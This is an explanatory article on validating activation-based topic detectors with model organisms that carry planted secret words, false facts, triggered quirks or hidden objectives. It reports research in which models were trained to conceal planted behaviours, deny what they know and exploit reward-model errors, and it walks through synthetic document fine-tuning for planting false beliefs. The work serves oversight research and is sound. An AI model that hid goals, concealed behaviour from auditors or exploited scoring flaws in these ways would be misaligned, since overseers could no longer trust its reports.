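# Validating internal topic detectors with models given planted knowledge or hidden objectives

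## What a topic detector is and why its accuracy is hard to check

A topic detector is a method that uses the internal state of a large language model to detect whether the model is processing a given subject, such as chemical weapons or the user's gender. The internal state consists of numbers that the model computes as it turns input text into output text. People who oversee a model want topic detectors because the model can work something out and act on it without writing about it, which leaves little evidence for a monitor that reads only the text. They also want them because running a detector takes little extra computation, since the model computes the numbers anyway.

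Checking a detector is harder than building one because nobody has an independent record of what a model was processing at a given word to compare with the detector's output. Researchers can partly solve this by training a known fact, secret word or goal into a model and then testing whether the detector finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in laboratory biology.

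### How a language model produces activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues, likens the vector to a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. By the last layer, it encodes the prediction. The model then multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

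The layers in between add whatever the model has inferred. The value of the vector at one layer and one token is an activation, written h below. A topic detector is a rule that maps h to yes or no.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest rule is a linear probe:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products, and b is a constant. The probe flags the subject when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. To find w and b, a researcher runs texts with and without the subject through the model, stores the activations and fits the weights and constant so that the scores separate the two groups. For a whole message, researchers usually average w·h over all the tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares this baseline with more elaborate designs.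 Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out that using a second language model to read every exchange could double the cost of running the first, whereas a probe adds only its own small calculation. Google has since put probes for cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe can also run word by word. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on several open models. They ran the ambition probe along a story in Llama-3-8B, where an activation has 4,096 numbers. The probe's output rose when a phrase implied ambition and fell once the story moved on.

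Sparse autoencoders start from the other end, without any list of subjects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions out of a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The d's are directions, called features, and each f measures how much of its direction is present in an activation. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one activation. The training uses no labels, so a person or a language model names each feature afterwards by describing what the texts on which it is strongest have in common. A topic detector uses the feature whose description fits the subject and flags any token where that feature's f is high. Abdelwahab and colleagues object that nobody can choose in advance which concepts the autoencoder will learn. The subject an overseer cares about may therefore have no feature of its own.

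The logit lens needs neither labels nor extra training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's last step early, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and the detector flags the subject when its name is near the top. The method's weakness is that it assumes all layers encode information in the same way, which holds fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

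Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct this. They ask how a small nudge to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would shift the final layer's vector at that token and at all later ones. To a first approximation the answer is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, and they average it over token positions and a thousand ordinary prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

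Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging removes the effects an activation has only in one context and keeps what it tends to make the model write in general.

In their clearest example, the model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens ranks it high in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider component of the activations for the ant component and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to 6. This is very direct evidence that the model was processing a subject that did not appear in the text.

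The basic lens only covers subjects whose name is a single token, which excludes subjects like "reward hacking". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), he still expected the lens to give many false positives and miss important things, and he valued it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

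For a single chosen word, the Jacobian lens is close to a linear probe whose weights come from the model itself instead of from labelled texts. Measuring how often it is wrong still requires labelled texts.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose we know that the model is processing the subject in four of nine passages and not in the other five. The detector scores the four passages at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other five at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

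With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four true cases, so its recall (the share of true cases flagged) is 75%. It also flags one of the five negative cases, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then misses a second true case and recall falls to 50%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The four positive and five negative passages form 20 pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five negatives, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.85.

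A detector with a high AUROC can still be of little practical use, because an overseer with millions of messages can tolerate only a very low rate of false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold tuned to a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The 2% setting would produce 20,000 false alarms per million neutral turns.

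### Where the labels run out

All three measures need to know which cases are truly positive. For most subjects the only available source is the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write pairs of similar sentences, one with ambition in it and one without, and a prompted classifier confirm which was which. Each activation then received the label of its sentence. The label therefore records what was written, while the detector is supposed to report what the model was processing, and the two can differ:

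| | The model is processing the subject | The model is not processing the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **The subject is in the text** | Text label: yes. Correct. | Text label: yes. Wrong. |
| **The subject is not in the text** | Text label: no. Wrong. | Text label: no. Correct. |

Labels taken from text are correct only when the topic of the text matches the topic the model is processing. A detector that only recognises words will pass a test set made up entirely of such cases, and probes do rely on wording.

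The top right cell is easy to overlook. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a prompt that named two strategies, repeating its last choice and switching to the other option, and told it how the last choice had turned out. The Jacobian lens strongly showed only the strategy that fitted the outcome, whereas a label based on the text would have marked both as present.

The bottom left cell, where the model processes a subject that doesn't appear in the text, matters most for oversight. Examples include a concealed goal or an unspoken guess about the user. Labels based on the text wrongly mark these subjects as absent, so when a detector correctly identifies one, it is scored as a false alarm.

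Researchers have also tried to label cases where a model processes a topic without writing about it in its answer, for example by using the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that a stated intention to deceive is a clear positive example. But if the labels depend on such statements, every case of unstated deception is labeled honest, and researchers cannot tell from the evaluation whether a detector responds to deception in general or only to deception put into words. Their argument is about deception, but it also applies to any topic a model can process without mentioning it.

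Another way to test a detector is to tell the model to avoid a topic. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained probes on prompts that evoke a concept and matched prompts that omit it, then applied them to cases where the model was told to suppress the concept and its output complied. The concept is then absent from the output but normally still present in the prompt, because the instruction has to name what it prohibits. Gurnee and colleagues found that a bare mention can raise a concept in the Jacobian lens almost as much as an instruction to concentrate on it, so a probe that fires in this setting may be detecting the mention.

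Puzzles like the one about the spider do better. Answering them requires an intermediate step that the model doesn't write down, so the experimenter knows what that step should be and can test it by swapping in a different one. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the answer that matched the new step Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer 70% of the time. This method gives real labels for the bottom left cell, but only for topics that a short factual question can force the model to use. It is hard to see what question would do that for a hidden goal.

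### Planting a subject

Planting knowledge in a model widens the range of cases in which a detector can be checked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model must infer it from example hints. In a second set-up, they trained the model on 500 personal questions whose answers all assumed a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing the gender. The logit lens and SAE features then showed words and concepts for "female" while the model was refusing to answer. The researchers describe these examples as cherry-picked.

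This is useful for validation because the experimenters chose the secret, so they know what a correct detector should report. They can also compare the model with its base model, the same model before the secret was planted. However, Cywiński and colleagues concede that the hints sometimes give the word away, so a reader could guess it from the text without access to activations.

Planting a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. A common method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat the fact as true. Smith and colleagues initially hoped that this would settle what a model believes, but gave up that hope. Sometimes the model doesn't believe the fact after training, and checking whether it does requires much the same methods as for any other model. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and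 Roger (2026) use a modest definition, under which a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. In that sense, planting a fact and then checking the model's behaviour can establish that the model believes it.

### Holding a subject and using it

A topic detector is supposed to report whether a model is using X at a given token. Planting X alone establishes that the model holds X (model-level ground truth), but not at which tokens the model uses it (token-level ground truth). For example, a model with a secret word also writes recipes and corrects spelling, presumably without using the word.

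The source of the negative examples can greatly affect a detector's scores. A detector might give the same high score to every token the planted model processes and never fire on the base model. If the positives come from the planted model and the negatives from the base model, its recall is 100%, its false-positive rate is zero and its AUROC is 1.0. If both come from the planted model, with tokens where the secret is in use as positives and the rest as negatives, all of them get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

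In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 versions of the open model Qwen3-8B on the same guessing game, each with one of five secret words. They recorded activations while the models gave hints, refused to answer, or handled requests unrelated to the game. Linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even on the unrelated requests. The researchers interpret this as a lasting trace of each trained model, and do not conclude that the models were using the word during those requests. They note that the probes may have learned to recognise the models, because activations from the same models appeared in both the training and the test data.

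A model can contain a genuine trace of a topic without using it in what it does next. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites the standard test for this, which is to remove the direction that a probe reads and see whether the model's performance changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different parts of the model. Disabling the parts that only the score depended on made the score collapse but seldom changed the output. Disabling the parts that only the output depended on changed the output every time but barely moved the score.

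The Jacobian lens can also show a word that the model's output doesn't depend on for some tasks, and miss information that the model does use. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when Claude was asked to name the language of the passage or a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens.

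Token-level labels therefore require work beyond planting the secret. The experimenter needs prompts that require the secret, prompts that don't, and preferably an intervention to confirm which are which. Bersia and Gaintseva provide such prompts by contrasting hints with unrelated requests. They also applied the logit lens to the average difference between the planted model's activations and the base model's. The secret word stood out strongly when the more cooperative models gave hints. On unrelated requests it was harder to recover, and for models trained to refuse questions about the secret it sometimes ranked little better than in a comparison with shuffled labels. The lens results thus varied somewhat with the task, whereas the probes' accuracy had hardly changed.

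## Choosing what to plant and training it in

Token-level labels require contrasting prompts, which are much easier to write for some subjects than for others. Researchers have planted secret words, facts about the user, false facts about the world, quirks that appear only in certain contexts, and hidden goals. The training method also influences which texts will later activate the subject.

### What to plant

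The simplest label is the secret word from the guessing game. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models on the game, each with its own word from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. A larger model wrote the training conversations. In them, the assistant gives hints based on etymology or common associations, and the user guesses wrong or asks for another hint, so the word never appears in the training text.

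Hints again count as positive cases and unrelated requests as negatives. The other 19 models provide a second set of negatives, since a detector for "smile" shouldn't fire on a model whose word is "dance", even though both models play the same game. Every secret word is a single token, which suits the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that this is a relatively simple kind of hidden knowledge. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a detector could find a subject that takes a whole sentence to describe.

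A fact about the user is harder to guess from the model's answers, which often look like ordinary helpful advice. The gender models described earlier were trained on questions, such as those about health guidelines, where the right answer depends on the user's gender. These questions are the positive cases, and questions with the same answer for everyone are the negatives. The training recipe works for either gender, so an experimenter can give the same prompt to a "female" model and a "male" model. The correct labels differ between the two models, which rules out the prompt's wording as an explanation for the detector's output. Because the models' answers will also differ, the experimenter should take the activations from the prompt.

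Cywiński and colleagues also trained a model to follow hidden instructions. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The instruction might be to reply in Polish, to use three sentences or to write only in capitals. The model learned from 43,000 examples to obey the instruction without decoding it in its answer. Because the instruction changes from prompt to prompt, one model provides both positive and negative cases for each instruction. The drawback is that the instruction is still in the prompt in encoded form, and the base model could already decode some Base64.

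False facts are useful for testing whether a detector can identify which version of a fact a model is using. Suppose an experimenter teaches a model that cakes bake at 450°F and then asks it to write code for a smart oven. A baking detector would fire on any model because the request concerns ovens. A more informative test is whether a detector finds 450°F in the trained model and 350°F in the base model on the same request.

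The fact also has to be plausible enough for the model to accept it, but not so plausible that the base model would guess it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sorted 24 false facts into four groups, from invented events after the end of the model's training data to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The probability the base model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the model would believe the fact after planting (r² near 0.6 on most measures). But the base model is a poor negative case for many of the invented recent events, because it already favoured them. The researchers had picked surprising real events, and it seemed more likely that those events had not happened.

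A quirk with a trigger lets the experimenter turn the topic on or off by changing the prompt. For example, if a model is trained to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters, questions about defence budgets are positives and questions about gardening are negatives. The experimenter should score only the tokens before the first mention of submarines, because after that a detector could pick up the topic from the text. Military text is also close in meaning to submarines, so the base model has to answer the same questions for comparison.

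*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, several of which have triggers of this kind. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In an early example of the approach, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models in 2023 to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They knew the right answer to every question, so they could test whether a detector found it while the model was writing a wrong one.

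A hidden objective is the closest match to what overseers worry about, but its labels are the weakest. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The experimenters know the goal, and on a prompt where a known error can be exploited, the answer can show that the model is acting on it. On other prompts, nobody knows whether the model is using the goal. One cautious option is to count a prompt as positive only if the goal makes the model's answer differ from the base model's, and to leave the rest unlabelled.

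| Plant | Positive cases | Negative cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Hints about the word | Unrelated requests; models with other words | The hints can give the word away |
| Fact about the user | Questions whose answer depends on it | Questions with one answer for everyone; a model with the opposite fact | The answer can give the fact away |
| Encoded instruction | Prompts that contain it | Prompts with a different instruction | The subject is in the prompt in encoded form |
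| False fact | Tasks where it changes the answer | Unrelated tasks; the base model on the same tasks | The prompt usually concerns the same subject |
| Quirk with a trigger | Prompts with the trigger, up to the first mention | Prompts without the trigger; the base model | The trigger can be close in meaning to the quirk |
| Hidden objective | Prompts where it changes the answer | Hard to establish | The model might use it anywhere |

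### Synthetic document fine-tuning, step by step

Secret words can be trained in with a few hundred conversations. Facts about the world usually take synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which imitates how a model first learned about the world, from large numbers of documents that mention the same things. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, April 2025) describes the procedure. One of its examples is a set of false baking tips: preheat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F, and put frozen butter in the batter instead of butter at room temperature. The steps below follow that procedure, with some invented details in the cake example.

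1. **Describe the fictional world.** The experimenter starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the false claims are true. For the cakes, it would explain that professional bakers preheat to 450°F and use frozen butter, and it would give reasons. In a training text that Slocum and colleagues generated for the same false fact, the reasons include a dark crust, fast and even rising, and caramelised flavours. The background also settles questions that a bare claim would leave open, such as why the cakes don't burn.
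2. **List the key facts.** These summarise the description in short statements. Two of them would be "Bakers preheat the oven to 450°F" and "The butter goes into the batter frozen".
3. **Brainstorm document types.** For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it. For the oven temperature, these could include a cookbook chapter, a culinary school syllabus and an oven manual.
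4. **Plan specific documents.** The language model turns each type into several ideas. The oven manual could become a troubleshooting page for cakes that sink because the oven was below 450°F.
5. **Write the documents.** The language model writes several versions of each idea, with the universe context in its prompt so that the versions agree with one another.
6. **Revise them.** The language model criticises and rewrites each document. This removes leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and lapses into the truth, such as a recipe that calls for 350°F.
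7. **Train on them.** The experimenter fine-tunes the target model on the documents as though they were ordinary pre-training text.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the planted beliefs. They corrected this in June 2025 after finding that a bug had left the universe context out of the prompt that generated the first drafts, so those drafts were unusually poor and sometimes contradicted the fictional world. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less.

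The bug fits what Slocum and colleagues found when they revised a set of poor documents in different ways. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context improved the results substantially, as did stating the false fact more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent made no clear difference.

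Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but with more varied documents the model applied the fact much more often in tasks that were only indirectly related to it. A detector test needs such tasks because their prompts can require the fact without stating it.

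Generated documents also share patterns that the experimenter may not notice. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" across its synthetic data. The team fixed this by giving the generating model a list of things to avoid and some randomly generated names to use. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text. As a result, a trained model often named the planted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. They advise telling the generating model not to present the fact as unexpected. Otherwise, a detector might respond to the surprised tone instead of the subject.

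### The training run

SDF uses the same loss as pre-training. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

SDF loss = −Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over every token of the document

When a document contains "preheat the oven to 450°F", the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to "450" after the preceding words. Repeating this over thousands of different documents changes what the model predicts about cakes in general.

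Most researchers don't adjust all of the model's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original table of weights W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + s·B·A

The tables B and A are long and thin, and the length of their short side is the adapter's rank. The scaling factor s is fixed. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a rank-64 adapter has about 1.05 million trainable numbers instead of 67 million, or roughly 1.6% as many. Setting s to zero restores the base model exactly, which makes it easy to run the same text through both models.

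Published runs use broadly similar amounts of data:

| Run | Training data for one plant | Adapter rank |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, false facts | Usually 40,000 documents (range 10,000–80,000) | 64 for open models |
| Slocum and colleagues, false facts | 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, plus 40,000 web texts | 64 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, behaviours through documents | 40,000 documents | 64 |
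| Sheshadri and colleagues, behaviours through conversations | 6,000 conversations | 64 |
| Apollo Research, false facts | About 9,600 documents of about 2,100 tokens | 32 |

Slocum and colleagues and Apollo Research each used document sets of around 20 million tokens. Generating that much text cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Belief in the false fact typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most. An experimenter can save money by training several times on a smaller set, but this works less well for implausible facts. For example, one false fact was that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model agreed with it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 documents, but 50% of the time when 2,000 documents were repeated to fill the same training time.

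A small adapter can also be enough with more training. Rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, did much worse than rank-64 ones after one pass over the documents but performed well after ten. However, on the false facts that most clearly contradict common knowledge, Wang and colleagues got better results by training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B than by using an adapter.

SDF can damage the model in other ways. Wang and colleagues saw little loss of general ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B but a large loss in GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the large loss to the restricted form of training that OpenAI's service allowed. At Apollo Research, 2% to 10% of answers from the open model gpt-oss-120b trailed off into random tokens or text resembling pre-training documents. This matters for a detector test because damage can make a model's activations differ from the base model's in ways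 unrelated to the planted subject.

One way to limit the damage is to plant the documents earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents after pre-training but before the fine-tuning that teaches a model its values and conduct. A researcher who commented on the Apollo notes reported using a similar order for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B, with chat training after the documents. That model used the planted knowledge and performed as well as a version without it. However, the experimenter has to redo the later training for every plant.

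### Keeping the subject out of unrelated text

A model trained only on documents about one subject tends to bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues planted a false account of how the US drug regulator approved Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model gave Relyvrio as an example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject also creates strong biases in the activations. This makes the negative cases in a detector test less reliable, because the model may represent Relyvrio internally even when the prompt is only about careers.

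The usual remedy is to dilute the training data. Slocum and colleagues mixed in one ordinary web text for every synthetic document. Cywiński and colleagues had only 300 conversations for each secret word, so they added ten times as many unrelated chat examples, and they did the same for the gender models. Both groups give this kind of bias as their reason.

Slocum and colleagues also put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document and left it out of the loss. The model learns to write about the planted fact after the marker, and is less likely to write about it elsewhere. It still learns the fact, because the rest of the document counts towards the loss. Together with the web text, the marker sharply reduced stray mentions and had little effect on belief. The models still mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than the base model did.

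The Apollo team had the opposite problem. Their models could recall the planted information when asked, but didn't use it in the tasks the team wanted to study. The team therefore dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web text, and wrote documents closer to the test. When the test was to refactor TypeScript code, a document about rules for refactoring TypeScript worked better than one about regulators' general preferences. Putting the actual test prompts at the start of the documents improved recall the most, but some models then lost much of their ability to hold a conversation.

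A detector test needs the subject to be active in the positive cases and absent from the negative ones. Diluting the training data helps keep the subject out of the negatives, while dropping the dilution makes it more active in the positives but also more likely to appear in the negatives. It seems better to keep the dilution and get positives from tasks that can't be done correctly without the planted fact. Training on the test prompts is especially risky, since a detector could then respond to the familiar prompt whether or not the model was using the fact.

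### Planting a behaviour with conversations or preferences

SDF can plant behaviours as well as facts. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without demonstrating it. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observe an invented model, PRISM-4, showing the behaviour to be planted. When the trained model is told that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.

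In transcript distillation, the experimenter trains the target model on examples of the behaviour itself. Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a version of Claude to play PRISM-4 with one of the 14 behaviours and had another model elicit that behaviour in conversation. The scenarios included borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear, so that the target model would learn when not to show it. For each behaviour, they collected 3,000 such conversations and added 3,000 ordinary ones. They used the same loss as in SDF, but summed it only over the assistant's tokens.

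For a flattering model, the synthetic documents state that PRISM-4 flatters its users, which ties the behaviour to its name. The transcripts contain flattering replies, which tie the behaviour to the situations that prompt it. A detector that looks for the word "flattery" should probably do better on the model trained with documents. In the model trained with transcripts, the behaviour may be active only while the model writes a reply, and perhaps not in a form that any single word describes.

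The format of the training text explains only part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues also planted false facts with invented conversations, including one in which a user designing a baking course learns that 450°F is the professional standard. Training only on the assistant's replies produced weaker belief than training on documents. When the loss also covered the user's messages, the conversations worked as well as the documents. Anyone comparing the two methods should therefore report which tokens the loss covered.

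Conversation training also has weaker effects on questions further in meaning from the training data. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their views less on such questions, though the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. A prompt far from the training conversations is therefore a doubtful positive case, even if the planted behaviour ought to apply to it.

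Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, the experimenter marks answer A as better than answer B and trains the model to reduce this loss:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability a frozen copy gives it, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the frozen copy.

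To plant the submarine quirk this way, the experimenter would ask about a defence budget and pair a good answer that mentions submarines with an equally good one that doesn't, marking the first as better. For gardening questions, the answer without submarines would be marked as better. The two answers differ mainly in the quirk, so the training signal is concentrated on it. The gardening pairs teach the model where the quirk does not apply, which in principle should give cleaner negative cases than documents do. But the pairs have to be closely matched, because if the submarine answers are also longer or more enthusiastic, the model will learn to give longer or more enthusiastic answers as well.

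### Training the model to keep its secret

When asked, models often confess, meaning that they describe their planted behaviour. Before any further training, all of the AuditBench models trained on documents confessed frequently. Most of those trained on transcripts didn't confess reliably, although some did when Sheshadri and colleagues prefilled their replies, forcing them to begin with chosen words. The models trained on documents probably confessed more readily because the documents had already described the behaviour.

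A model that reveals its planted secret when asked is a poor test of a topic detector, because the detector adds little to simply asking. The model's answer also puts the secret into the text. The logit lens, for instance, tends to show words that the model is about to write, so a high score on such a model could come entirely from reading the answer slightly early.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained their models not to confess. A language model generated ways to extract the secret, including direct questions, role-play and tricks, and tried them in conversation on a Claude model that had been told to act as PRISM-4. A classifier scored each reply from 1 to 10 for how much it gave away. For the simpler training method, another model rewrote any reply that scored 7 or more, removing the admission and keeping the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on the resulting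 conversations.

Their second method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), is related to DPO but uses separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs. The cleaned replies were the good examples and the original confessions were the bad ones. In both methods, the researchers included 1,000 conversations that display the behaviour so that the model would keep it while learning to conceal it. They trained a second adapter for concealment with the first one frozen, then added the two together.

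On 50 new prompts and prefills, both methods reduced confessions substantially, and KTO did so more than fine-tuning on cleaned replies alone. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that penalising the admission directly helps. However, KTO's bad examples contain descriptions of the hidden behaviour, which matters when validating a detector because a model trained on transcripts might otherwise never have seen such a description in its fine-tuning. The guessing game avoids this problem, because the model can learn to withhold the word from conversations that never contain it.

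Concealment training may also affect the model's internal activity when someone asks about the secret. The traces of "female" in the gender models' refusals might appear because the question brings up what the models were trained to withhold. Refusals are therefore a different kind of positive case from answers that use the gender, and pooling the two could hide the fact that a detector works only when someone has asked about the secret.

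## Checking that the model has taken up what was planted

Suppose an experimenter trains a model on documents about 450°F ovens, and a detector then shows no sign of 450°F. Either the detector missed the planted fact or the model never learned it. The experimenter needs separate evidence that the model learned the fact before counting the result as a miss.

The detector's purpose determines how strong that evidence must be. A detector for the subject of baking can be tested on any model that is processing that subject, even one that rejects 450°F as absurd. A detector meant to show which temperature the model relies on has to be tested on a model that relies on 450°F. Lie detectors need the strongest evidence. One common definition of a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the experimenter has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Much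 of the research on whether planting works comes from people who study beliefs and lies, so its standard of evidence is higher than some topic detectors need.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured belief depth, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They compared SDF with two other ways of planting a fact in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was prompting, for which a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and the researchers kept the most effective. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F.

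To test whether a model uses the false fact when reasoning about distantly related questions, the researchers gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked it about consequences, such as temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, and had it make rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

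Prompted and SDF models both used most of the false facts in these tests, while direct editing mostly failed. AlphaEdit often planted one consequence of a fact without the rest. Some of the SDF models' inferences were far removed from the planted fact. For example, planting a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while SDF models mostly kept it and often argued back with details from the fictional world. The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens with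 instructions to look for contradictions, but its rate of belief did not consistently fall.

In one of those reasoning traces, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice and then settled on 450°F. A detector that shows 350°F at that point is correct, so the appearance of the true fact doesn't always mean that the planting or the detector failed.

To test the activations, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones, on general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to each planted false fact and the true fact it replaced. A planted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. Most facts planted with SDF passed. Most facts supplied by prompting also passed, even though prompted models often abandoned such facts when challenged, so a truth probe alone is not enough to show that a model will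 maintain a belief under challenge.

A stricter version of the test asks whether any linear probe can tell planted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The true plants are a control, because a probe that merely recognised synthetic training would flag them too. These probes detected the facts planted by prompting and direct editing, and all but the most plausible SDF facts:

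| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour after SDF | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Holds up | Detects none |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Holds up | Detects 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds up | Detects them |
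| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often breaks down | Detects them |

Being detectable in this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact. Slocum and colleagues examined one strict probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The probe may have been responding to the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

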